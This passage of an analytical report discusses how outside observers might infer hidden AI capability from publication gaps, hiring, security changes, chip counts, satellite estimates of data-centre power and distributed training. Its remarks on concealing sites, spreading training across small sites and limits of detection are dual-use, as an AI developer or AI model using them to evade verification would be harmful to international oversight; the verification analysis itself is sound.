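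Wang suspects that the NSA already knew about a weakness in 2015 and that AI has only rediscovered it. This would explain why the agency dropped the smaller curves. Wang writes that Menezes suspects the same thing. Whitehouse described the discovery as new, which is evidence against the theory, but he may not know everything the NSA knew in 2015. The theory also depends on the discoveries affecting elliptic curves, which neither company has confirmed. As with DES, the answer may take decades to become public.

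### How markets reacted

Bitcoin fell sharply. Its owners authorise payments with signatures based on elliptic curves, so investors had an obvious reason to worry about Valsorda's conclusion. By Thursday it had reached a two-year low, according to Constantin (2026), in *Prince*. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) gives these approximate prices:

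| Time | Price of one bitcoin |
|---|---|
| Close on Tuesday 1 December | $59,600 |
| Just before the companies' statement on Saturday | $43,300 |
| Within three minutes of the statement | $44,700 |
| Saturday mid-afternoon | $43,200 |

Bitcoin's price fell by more than a quarter between Tuesday's close and Saturday, while shares in cybersecurity companies rose. The companies' reassurance on Saturday lifted the price by about 3%, but the gain disappeared within hours. Investors may have noticed that the statement left open whether bitcoin's own mathematics was affected.

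Bitcoin's price was in some ways a better indicator than Lithium Corporation's share price had been, because Bitcoin trades all day and its value depends heavily on one kind of cryptography. But most of this fall in price came after the NSA had made the discoveries public. The investors who sold were reading the same advisories and posts as everyone else, so an analyst who treated the fall as further evidence of a broken algorithm would have counted those sources twice. Some investors may have sold only because they expected others to panic.

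An earlier fall in price would have been more informative, because employees at two AI companies, officials in at least two governments and staff at Cloudflare all knew something before the public did and could have traded or talked. Researchers could use an event study to look for unusual price movements in the preceding weeks, but rumours had been public since October, so even a clear result would not show that anyone had traded on a secret.

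### What other governments could learn

The American government did not need these signs, because the companies had told it directly, and Britain did not need them either. The signs mattered to everyone else, including governments that Washington had not briefed. By Wednesday evening, such a government would have known that American AI companies had found something that concerned cryptography already in use. It could also have worked out from the unchanged advice on lattices that the NSA still trusted the replacements, but it could not have learned how close anyone was to a practical attack.

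The organisations that had been told of the discovery gave conflicting clues about this. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. The NCSC kept its existing deadline of the end of 2030 for the most important systems, although Whitehouse insisted that it was not optional. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) advised organisations to prepare for cryptography to change faster than they were used to.

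The companies may have hurried because they understood the danger best, or because they wanted to set an example after a frightening week. The NCSC may have kept its date because the danger was distant, or because large organisations could not realistically move faster. A foreign government could sensibly have started replacing vulnerable systems without knowing which of these explanations were right.

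A rival government could also use the advisory to plan attacks. Once it knew that AI had found weaknesses in existing cryptography, it had good reason to have its own models and mathematicians look for them. The NSA could not warn the owners of vulnerable systems without also informing its rivals.

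## Publication, hiring and security at AI companies

A government watching an AI company can look for a gap in its publications, like the one Flerov noticed in fission research, and for changes in whom it hires and how it guards its models. All of these can also have ordinary causes, so an analyst has to know what is normal for a company before treating a change as evidence of a breakthrough.

### From open papers to withheld methods

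When OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020, it published the model's size and a breakdown of its training data. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the size, hardware, data and training method, and OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons. Customers could use GPT-4 from the day of the report, so they could test its abilities without knowing how OpenAI had built it.

AI companies now commonly withhold technical details. *Research and Development*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, size, amount of data or training time for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Safety documents can also be late. In April, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had still not published a model card, which describes a model and its safety tests, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI had published the equivalent for its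 Deep Research model weeks late. The public already knew about both models, so the delays did not conceal their existence.

Google DeepMind had long published its research openly, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had tightened its publication rules. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists had told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the newspaper's report that "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months and that researchers often had to convince several colleagues a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine DeepMind now releasing the transformer papers, which described the design behind most of today's language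 models.

Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind held back research in which Google's models did badly, as well as research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. A company with this policy may stop publishing on a subject because its research is going badly, while an analyst looking for a breakthrough would infer that the research is going well.

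### Counting papers

The scientists who talked to the Financial Times were inside sources, and an outsider who only counted papers would probably have missed the new rules. Google announces roughly how many papers its staff will present at ICML and NeurIPS, two of the main machine-learning conferences. The table uses the figures from Google Research's *Google at NeurIPS 2023* (2023), *Google at NeurIPS 2025* (2025), *Google at ICML 2025* (2025) and *Google at ICML 2026* (2026). The totals come from Paper Copilot's *NIPS statistics* and *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*, NeurIPS (2025) and Paper Digest's *ICML 2026 Papers & Highlights* (2026).

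| Conference | Google papers | All accepted papers | Google's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2023 | over 170 | 3,218 | about 5.3% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | over 175 | 5,290 | about 3.3% |
| ICML 2025 | over 140 | 3,260 | about 4.3% |
| ICML 2026 | over 130 | over 6,500 | about 2% |

Google's output at ICML hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, but its share fell by about half because the conference doubled in size. At ICLR, a third large conference, the number fell from over 125 in *Google at ICLR 2025* (2025) to a little over 95 in *Google at ICLR 2026* (2026). The new rules may have caused some of that drop, but one year's drop at one conference is weak evidence.

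The figures are also easy to misread. *Google at ICML 2024* (2024) gives a little over 85 papers, apparently for Google Research alone, while the 2025 figure includes DeepMind. An analyst who missed this difference would think Google's output rose by nearly two thirds in the year DeepMind's restrictions became known. The totals also combine every subject, so Google could have stopped publishing on one sensitive topic without changing them much.

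Studies of the whole industry have similar problems. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of papers with at least one industry author at five AI conferences, tracked from 2014 to 2024, peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share with industry funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 9% in 2022, despite a decline after 2020. The latter paper suggests that companies were moving to quicker and cheaper ways of publishing.

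In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) studied AI preprints, which are papers posted online without waiting for peer review. They found that the number written entirely by industry authors rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Their total sample grew from 12,520 to 44,832 preprints over the same period, so companies' share could have fallen even as they published more.

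Maganur and Kejriwal used a language model to sort the papers by type of institution. They tested three models on 100 records they had checked by hand, and the models were right 86% to 91% of the time. Errors this common would not hide a large trend if they stayed similar from year to year, but they could easily hide a modest change at one company.

Stanford HAI reports that China leads the world in the number of AI publications, and that its share of the 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted 544 papers that Alibaba wrote with universities, compared with 203 for Tencent and only 57 for Google. Google has presented more than 57 papers at a single conference, so the low figure reflects what the study counted and does not show that Google is unusually secretive.

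Several leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, have also released models that anyone can download, with reports on how they trained them. If one of these developers suddenly stopped, the change would be easier to notice than continued silence from OpenAI. But the developer might only have decided to sell its best model instead of giving it away.

### When silence would be better evidence

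In 1940 American physicists needed Breit's committee to keep fission papers out of the journals. AI companies already withhold their most valuable methods, so a breakthrough may not visibly change what they publish.

Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, is an extreme example. According to FutureSearch, it has released no models, papers or products, and a rumoured launch in August 2026 never happened. The company may have made a remarkable discovery or very little progress. As with GCHQ in the 1970s, outsiders can't look for a drop in publications because there were no earlier ones.

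Silence on a single subject, like the gap in cryptography that Cook noticed, is better evidence, but only if papers on that subject used to appear often enough for a gap to be surprising. Suppose a company publishes an average of four papers a year on a training method, at random times. It will publish none in a given six months about 14% of the time, so an analyst who follows 50 such subjects should expect about seven to be silent in any six months by chance. If the company averages 16 papers a year, it will publish none by chance in only about one in 3,000 six-month periods.

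Papers tend to cluster around conferences, so gaps are more common than this calculation suggests. A new publication rule, such as a six-month embargo, can also cause a gap, because papers on the subject may disappear for about six months and then resume. A gap of a year or more needs another explanation.

An analyst could also check what researchers who used to publish are working on now. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold paper authors. AlphaFold is DeepMind's Nobel-winning system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The newspaper had analysed recent job moves and talked to people familiar with the matter, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. If those scientists stop publishing on proteins, the most likely reason is that they were reassigned.

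Researchers who leave a company may also stop publishing for a while. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes contracts that keep some former DeepMind employees out of the industry for up to a year. It would be more suspicious if several specialists stayed on the same team but stopped publishing on their main subject while their colleagues published as usual.

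A company may have commercial reasons for withholding research. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that a company might hold back even safety research so that corporate customers see the company as the only safe supplier.

### Job advertisements

A company usually has to tell job applicants something about the work. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) examined the vacancies at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in early March 2026. They grouped the jobs by purpose and searched the descriptions for clues to the companies' plans.

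OpenAI was advertising 15 jobs for work on a consumer device. One was for an engineer to build imaging systems for a portable, battery-powered device, another involved running AI models on the device itself, and a third mentioned custom chips. Denain and Hutcheson inferred a portable device with a camera and its own AI chip. The public already knew that OpenAI was working on hardware, so the advertisements added details about a known project, as Lithium Corporation's share price had for Alchian.

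The advertisements were less useful for judging research. Anthropic was recruiting people to build realistic simulations for training models to carry out long tasks. This showed what it wanted its models to learn, but not how well they were learning it.

Only 7% of OpenAI's vacancies and 12% of Anthropic's were in research, while sales and related jobs made up 28% and 31%. The share of research jobs falls whenever a company advertises more jobs in sales, so these figures don't mean that research was shrinking. OpenAI's 21 vacancies for chip development were about 3% of its total, which implies roughly 700 vacancies, about 50 of them in research. A secret project that needed five new people would hardly affect those numbers, and one that used existing staff would not affect them at all.

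Denain and Hutcheson warned that a team with 20 vacancies might be large and growing or might not exist yet, and that one advertisement could lead to ten hires or none. Bernard's *Tech Workers Stung by Job Listings That Aren’t Real* described applicants who found that employers weren't hiring for the jobs they advertised. Denain and Hutcheson didn't compare their inferences with what the companies later did, so their study gives no error rate. That comparison is now possible for two of the companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, because Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of their vacancies.

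Alarming job advertisements can have harmless explanations. In July 2026, Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reported that Anthropic was hiring specialists in catastrophic harms, for salaries in the mid to upper $200,000s. Anthropic said that it regularly hired such people to test its systems before release, and that it named the exact harm in each job title to attract the right candidates. An analyst would have to know how often Anthropic had advertised such jobs before to judge whether these advertisements were unusual enough to suggest that it might have built something newly dangerous.

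Military programmes are probably harder to trace through job advertisements. OpenAI and Anthropic were each advertising ten jobs selling to governments, and three of the twenty concerned national security. These advertisements showed that the companies wanted defence customers, but not whether either had a classified project. Peierls and Fuchs had better evidence of what German physicists were doing, because the lecture lists they used covered most of the profession and not just the jobs an employer chose to advertise.

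### Departures and staff profiles

People often assume that senior scientists who change companies know which company is ahead. In June 2026, a Fortune columnist discussed why Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the original transformer paper, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, had left Google DeepMind. The columnist doubted that one of them would have left unless the scientific opportunity at Anthropic was better, which would be bad news for Google (Fortune, 2026).

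This was a reasonable guess about what the scientist believed. But Google's public models were already often outside the top five on performance rankings. The scientist could see those rankings too, so treating the departure as separate evidence of Google's weakness would partly count the rankings twice. Someone may also leave because of a new manager, a disagreement about research or an offer of shares in a growing company.

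Counting many moves should even out some of these personal reasons. A report by the investment firm SignalFire, described in Fortune (2025), found that engineers were increasingly more likely to leave OpenAI and DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. Anthropic's models were ahead of Google's by June 2026, which seems to support using these moves as an indicator, but so were OpenAI's, even though OpenAI had also been losing engineers to Anthropic. A fast-growing company will usually gain more people from its rivals than it loses to them, with or without a breakthrough.

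Even basic counts of researchers' moves can disagree. Keenable, a web search company, produced two tallies of moves between leading AI laboratories from January 2025 to August 2026. *Frontier AI researcher moves since 2025* lists 31 moves, more than half of them away from OpenAI, and names Meta as the main destination. *Frontier AI talent movement* lists only 25, despite using a broad definition of a frontier laboratory, and names OpenAI as the main destination. An analyst could have concluded that OpenAI was losing researchers or attracting them, depending on which tally they used.

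### When AI does the research

A laboratory whose AI can do the work of junior researchers may stop hiring them, as Toner and colleagues suggested. But a shortage of junior jobs can have other causes. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* examined 69 jobs at AI safety organisations. Only 11 listed a minimum level of experience, and the median for those was four years. The share of jobs for beginners at Anthropic was almost the same. The sample is small, but it suggests that Anthropic's preference for experienced people is common in the field and is not good evidence of automation inside the company.

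Smaller workforces are not much better as evidence. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports data from the research firm PitchBook showing that private companies worth at least $1 billion have fewer employees than such companies used to, but cautions that it is hard to know how much of the decline is due to AI. Some companies may have cut staff to please investors or because they had overhired.

AI makes a sudden search for specialists a less reliable sign of a secret breakthrough. During the Second World War, a country that wanted an atomic bomb had to gather physicists. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of its work on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. An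 outsider watching for Anthropic to recruit number theorists would have had no warning of this work.

METR points out that simple prompts can hide the expertise people contribute when they choose a problem, train the model and check the answer. A company may therefore still need specialists, but perhaps only a few, and it may already employ them. If a laboratory has capable AI, a lack of unusual hiring is weak evidence against a secret breakthrough.

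### Security and travel

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its security by keeping some of its technology on computers isolated from outside networks, using fingerprint checks to control entry to certain rooms and allowing staff to discuss some projects only with approved colleagues. OpenAI reportedly feared spying, particularly after it accused DeepSeek of copying from its models. This information also came from inside sources, in this case people close to the company.

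An analyst who had inferred that OpenAI was hiding an advanced model would have been right. By that July, the company had an unreleased model that could perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. But leading companies almost always have an unreleased model, so the same guess would usually be right even if security had not changed.

OpenAI also had good reason to worry about theft. According to AI Frontiers, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and learned how its researchers designed models. An AI company's most valuable possession is often a model's weights, the numbers set during training, because a thief who copies them gets the model without paying to train it.

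RAND has defined five levels of protection for AI systems, from one that stops amateur hackers to one that could withstand the most capable attackers. Google said its protection for Gemini 2.5 was in line with the second level. AI Frontiers argues that the highest level would be too expensive for any single company, and that strict measures such as isolated networks could slow research and put off talented staff. If a company accepted these drawbacks without outside pressure, that would be better evidence of a valuable secret than buying new locks. Weak security doesn't rule out a secret breakthrough, because a company in a hurry may leave an important model poorly protected.

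Some companies openly link security to capability. According to Longterm Wiki, Anthropic strengthened its protection of model weights when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, under a policy that ties security to how dangerous a model might be. Anthropic called this a precaution and had not established that the model needed it. If a company with such a policy raised its security level without releasing a new model, outsiders would have reason to ask whether it had an internal one.

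Governments can also cause secrecy. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) described a reported American plan under which officials would have 30 days to review new models. During that time, companies would keep the models in high-security environments, record access in detail and limit which employees could use them. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported the same month that the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures. An outsider who heard only that a company had suddenly locked its own staff out of a model might suspect a breakthrough, even if the company was following a routine procedure.

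China's reported travel limits are similarly ambiguous. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States, for fear that they might reveal confidential information or be detained there and used in negotiations. The advice showed that Beijing considered its AI specialists valuable. But it went to people at several companies, so it could not show which company, if any, had made a breakthrough. Sudden limits on one small team, while its colleagues could still travel, would be more informative.

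A company may also go quiet before a public offering, when it first sells its shares on a stock exchange, because securities rules limit what it can say beforehand, though not everyone complies fully. In June 2026 The Information reported that Elon Musk had posted details of SpaceX's agreement with Anthropic that were missing from SpaceX's offering prospectus.

The same ordinary causes can affect publication, hiring and security together:

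| Ordinary cause | Publication | Hiring | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of theft | The company withholds its methods | It recruits security engineers | It restricts access to model weights |
| Regulation | It delays papers or reports during a review | It recruits lawyers and safety testers | It limits which staff can use a model |
| A coming product | It waits until the launch to publish | It recruits people with unusual skills | It tells only the project team |
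| A public offering | Its lawyers restrict public statements | It recruits finance and legal staff | It controls information that could affect the share price |

An analyst who sees all three changes at a company preparing a product launch should therefore not count them as three separate signs.

### Washington's pizza index

Some people believe that busy pizzerias near the Pentagon signal coming military action, because officials who work late order food. The X account Pentagon Pizza Report follows online estimates of how busy these restaurants are. On 12 June 2025 it reported a rise shortly before news broke of Israeli strikes on Iran, and many people shared the post as a successful prediction.

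Nobody has published a reliable error rate for the pizza index. Suppose the account watches six restaurants, and each is unusually busy one evening in twenty, independently of the others, because of something like a football match. At least one would then be unusually busy on about 26% of evenings, or about 97 times a year. Even if every crisis filled a pizzeria, an unusually busy restaurant would be less than four times as likely during a crisis as on an ordinary evening. To test the index, someone would have to record every busy evening for at least a year, before knowing what followed, and then count how many came just before a military operation.

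## Chips, data centres and electricity as signs of hidden AI capability

A company can stop publishing or lock its staff out of a model without any change visible by satellite, but the equipment for training a frontier model is harder to hide. Training requires tens of thousands of specialised chips, a building to hold them, a large supply of electricity and cooling machinery. An outsider who can measure any of these can estimate how much compute a developer has but, as with IG Farben's order for heavy water, not how well the work is going.

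In arms control, "national technical means" are a state's own instruments for watching other states, such as satellites and signals interception. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) apply the term more broadly, to any method a state can use without the other side's permission. They list remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Only whistleblowing needs an informant, although a government may have to steal another country's electricity records.

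### Counting chips and reading permits

Chip sales give a rough upper limit on the computing power a hidden AI project could have. Dividing a chipmaker's revenue by its average price gives the number of chips sold, so sales of $30 billion at $30,000 each would mean about a million chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) describes a worldwide count of this kind, based on financial reports and analysts' estimates. An H100 equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

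The next step is to work out who owns the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* starts from 20.2 million AI chips, of which researchers had traced 15.7 million to particular companies. About 1.1 million more were in China, and about 3.4 million belonged to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Researchers could probably trace many of these with more work, but roughly a million chips would remain unaccounted for. That is enough for several large secret projects, so sales figures alone cannot rule one out.

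Customs records can show where chips have gone. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for a region whose chip imports surge far beyond what its known data centres need. They also suggest that banks could flag unusually large purchases. Both methods are much less useful against a country that makes its own chips, and imported chips can change hands after they arrive.

Permits describe data centres before they are built. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates the size of data centres, notes that American sites normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel backup generators pollute. The permit lists the generators and their power. Developers often install enough generators to back up the whole site, so their combined power suggests how much electricity the site will use. But some of the largest AI sites have much less backup than that, plans change,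 and many governments do not put permits online.

### Estimating compute from above

Epoch AI's researchers distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by its combination of rows of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. They buy high-resolution satellite images to count the cooling units and use free, blurrier ones to follow construction.

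Cooling is useful because nearly all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat. The number of fans, their diameter and the size of each unit indicate how much heat it can remove. The calculation then has two steps:

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ power needed per chip

IT power is the power the computers use. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. The power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by the surrounding server and network equipment.

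At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The flow of cooling water listed in a permit corresponds to about 212 MW. Few estimates are this close, because those based on the specifications of cooling equipment can be off by up to a factor of two in either direction. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It adjusted its model to fit some of the sites it used for checking, so errors at unfamiliar sites may be larger.

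Mistaking one type of cooling for another can make a power estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI once calculated 1,500 MW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which was impossible for its size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Some standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips yet have no obvious fans outside. Independent evidence helps, as it did for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, where six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW per building and the researchers settled on 147 MW.

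Satellite images do not show the chips inside a data centre, so Epoch AI usually infers their type from the owner and the opening date, assuming that companies install chips about three months after buying them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that in 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz doubted the value of these images, arguing that the number of chips, their type and their power use are all hard to extract. The report acknowledges that satellites cannot see indoors but says the images are useful for checking what companies announce. It found that announcements about sites in Tennessee and the United Arab Emirates did not always match the construction visible from above.

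Infrared images show heat, so they can help establish whether a finished data centre is running. Wasil and colleagues consider them particularly promising for finding concealed sites, because large numbers of chips give off heat that is hard to hide. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones, but a foreign government can bar drones from its airspace.

### Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia

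Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, applies these methods to a data centre near Hohhot in northern China. Construction began in October 2023, and the first building was finished by June 2025. By then, satellite images showed the coloured blur of moving blades in some of its fans, so Epoch AI concluded that the building was running.

In March 2026 another building had its cooling towers, but a crane still stood over it and no water vapour was rising, so the researchers did not count it as fully operational. By May the fans were turning, cars were parked outside, and the researchers no longer saw the crane as a reason for doubt. A third building was running by August. Epoch AI expects a fourth to open in late December, an estimate based partly on local government notices.

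The August total was 170 MW of IT power and about 81,000 H100-equivalents. The page gives no error range, but if Epoch AI's usual factor of 1.4 applies, the power was probably between about 120 and 240 MW. The compute estimate is less certain because it also depends on the type of chip and on a reported rack occupancy of about 76% in the area.

Estimates of computing capacity based on power use depend heavily on the chip type. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, whereas a site full of real H100s uses roughly 1.3. An analyst who saw 170 MW and assumed Nvidia chips would have estimated about 130,000 H100s, some 60% too many. Combining images with sales records makes this mistake less likely, because the records help show which chips a company can buy.

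Some conclusions hold despite these errors. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger's capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Even if that figure were off by a factor of 1.4, Horinger would have only 5% to 10% of Colossus 2's capacity. But this compares only one site in each country, and China may have others that nobody has catalogued.

Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% chance that the true share was between 30% and 79%. Most of the rest is probably not secret, because the database concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and many data centres are too small or obscure to have attracted attention. A hidden site would be one of many data centres missing from the database.

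### From megawatts to a training run

Suppose an analyst finds a site that draws about 130 MW and is confident that it holds 100,000 H100s. The chip can do roughly 10^15 operations per second. Large training runs do not use chips perfectly, so the analyst assumes 40% of that speed, and a run of 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

This is about thirty times the compute of the most powerful models of 2024, which Wasil and colleagues put at roughly 10^25 operations.

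This estimate is less precise than it looks. H100s work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, a less exact format that Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use. With that format, the same site could do about 6 × 10^26 operations. The power estimate could also be wrong by a factor of 1.4, and the true rate of use might be 30% or 50%. Together, these three uncertainties give a range from under 2 × 10^26 to about 10^27 operations. The 90-day run length is also a guess, because nothing outside the building shows when a run starts or ends.

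Chips also become more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, uses an estimate that the arithmetic a chip does per watt is multiplied by about 1.6 each year. At that rate, it reaches about 4.1 times its starting level after three years, and a site with the latest chips could then do the same run on about 32 MW.

Recent growth at the largest sites suggests that energy efficiency is improving somewhat more slowly. Epoch AI finds that the record for compute at one site has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten, which implies that compute per watt rises by a factor of about 1.4 a year. At that rate, the run would need about 45 MW after three years. The site becomes much less conspicuous at either rate.

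Better training methods further reduce the power needed. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, or 27-fold over three years. Combined with more efficient chips, this would cut the site's power use from the original 130 MW to about 1.2 MW, roughly the consumption of 1,100 American homes. Both rates are rough estimates and may not continue, but progress would have to slow a great deal for the site to remain easy to find.

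Efficiency gains reduce the hardware needed to reach a fixed level of ability. Developers at the frontier have used these gains to build larger models, so their sites have become more visible. A government looking for a rival that competes in the usual way, by adding chips, should therefore find more evidence over time. But looking for large buildings may not reveal a rival that secretly reaches a dangerous level the leaders passed years ago, or one that has found a much better method.

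### What the chips are doing

Even a perfect estimate of a site's compute does not show who is using it, because AI companies rent much of their compute and often keep the contract details secret. Epoch AI lists a report that Anthropic would use Colossus 2, which SpaceX owns, from June 2026. An analyst who assigned every chip to its owner would have overestimated SpaceX's resources and underestimated Anthropic's. For a large site in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* says only that ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses the chips.

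The same chips can train a new model, answer customers or run experiments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a "large leap" between finding a data centre and knowing its use. News reports sometimes provide this information. TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek planned to use a large order of Huawei chips to serve users, not to train models, but that information came from people familiar with the plans.

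Changes in power use might help distinguish training from other work. Scher and Thiergart think this would be difficult if the operator were trying to deceive the observer. They are more hopeful about sensors close to the chips, especially if inspectors can briefly see the code and learn what each kind of work looks like. A foreign government watching from outside has neither nearby sensors nor access to the code. Baker and colleagues add that such measurements could at best distinguish broad types of work, such as development and deployment.

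Internal deployment makes the distinction between training and running models less useful. A company whose AI agents do its research is running finished models, much as it does for customers. It could move chips from customers to its own agents without building new data centres. If the agents then found a better way to train, the next model could be far more capable even if the company's chips, cooling and electricity use stayed the same.

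A large data centre is weak evidence of a breakthrough, because every leading developer wants one whether or not it has discovered anything. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1. A data centre's size is better evidence of what a developer could attempt. An analyst who is confident that a laboratory has only 5,000 chips can rule out the run in the example above, unless the laboratory rents more elsewhere or is willing to wait nearly five years.

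### Subtracting the public services

An outside observer could look for hidden activity by estimating a company's total compute, subtracting what its public services need, and asking what the rest is used for. The figures for the company here are invented.

Suppose a company has a million H100-equivalents, and its services process 20 trillion tokens a day. Tokens are the pieces of words a language model reads and writes. As a rule of thumb, a model does about two operations per token for each weight it uses. If it uses 200 billion weights, processing a day's tokens takes about 8 × 10^24 operations. Serving customers often uses chips less efficiently than training does, so suppose each chip runs at 20% of its top speed. It then does about 1.7 × 10^19 operations a day, and the services need about 460,000 chips. That leaves 540,000 for training, research and any secret work.

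Subtraction magnifies the errors in these estimates. If the estimate of total compute could be wrong by a factor of 1.4, the company has between about 710,000 and 1.4 million chips. If the estimate for public services could be wrong by a factor of two, they need between about 230,000 and 930,000. The remainder could then be anywhere from zero to nearly 1.2 million chips.

Better data would narrow this range, but much of it is inside the company:

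| What the analyst needs | Where an outsider might get it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the company owns or rents | Sales records, satellite images, company filings | Rental contracts are often secret |
| Amount of public use | Company announcements, surveys, web traffic | A long task can use far more tokens than a short question |
| Compute per token | Prices, response speed, models of similar design | Leading companies no longer publish the size of their models |
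| Spare capacity | Power use over time | Companies keep chips free for busy periods and repairs |

Spare capacity alone could hide a large amount of secret computing. Epoch AI notes that data centres typically average 60% to 80% of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance. An analyst who assumed that every chip was always busy could mistake idle machines for a secret project.

A large remainder would also be normal, since every frontier developer trains models and runs experiments. A sudden change might be more informative. If a company doubled its compute while limiting how much customers could use, outsiders could reasonably ask what the new chips were for. The company might be training an ordinary successor model or preparing for a product launch, and outsiders could not tell from the change alone.

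### Finding sites that nobody has declared

Everything so far assumes that the analyst knows where to look. To find an unknown site, the analyst has to distinguish it from ordinary buildings, which becomes much harder as the site gets smaller.

*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that outsiders can mostly find sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 MW, if nobody is trying to hide them. At that size the cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. A site a tenth as big can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container. The 10 MW figure depends heavily on one test, in which a program that identifies data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Four missed sites are too few to fix a precise limit. Intelligence agencies may also do better than other outsiders.

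Electricity records can be ambiguous too. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, unlike most offices and shops, but refrigerated warehouses, some factories and cryptocurrency mines do the same. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an American government count of 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. Wasil and colleagues warn that rough energy measurements may reveal only large violations of an agreement.

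Small secret data centres are also rare among the buildings that resemble them, so false positives become a serious problem. Suppose a country has a million medium-sized commercial buildings, 20 of which are secret data centres. A program that flags 80% of the secret sites and 1% of the other buildings would find 16 sites and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Analysts would need other evidence, such as deliveries or unusual security, to decide which buildings to examine more closely.

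Deliberate concealment makes detection harder, and *How to Catch a GPU* does not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. But Baker and colleagues point out that a project that takes special measures to hide from satellites may have to involve more contractors, any of whom could reveal it.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres. They count fewer than 20 factories that matter for AI chips, while hundreds of data centres use more than 10 MW and most of the industry's electricity goes to work other than AI. Inspectors could record chips as they leave the factory and check that they stay where their owners say they are. This would be more reliable than satellite images, but it requires cooperation from developers, or at least from chipmakers and their governments. It also doesn't account for chips that companies sold before tracking began.

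Baker and colleagues similarly treat satellite images and public information only as supplements, because a determined state could evade them. Their six main ways to check compliance with an agreement use security features in chips, devices attached to chips, and people who know about the work. Wasil and colleagues are more optimistic about remote sensing as a starting point, but they also expect a state to need several methods at once. The disagreement is partly about what images are used for, since an image may be enough to justify further investigation even if it could never prove that a country had kept a treaty.

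### Training across many small sites

A developer can train a model on chips spread across several sites. In a common method, each site trains its own copy of the model on a different part of the data, and the sites then exchange and combine their changes. If they exchange changes less often, they can use slower connections, though training may become less efficient.

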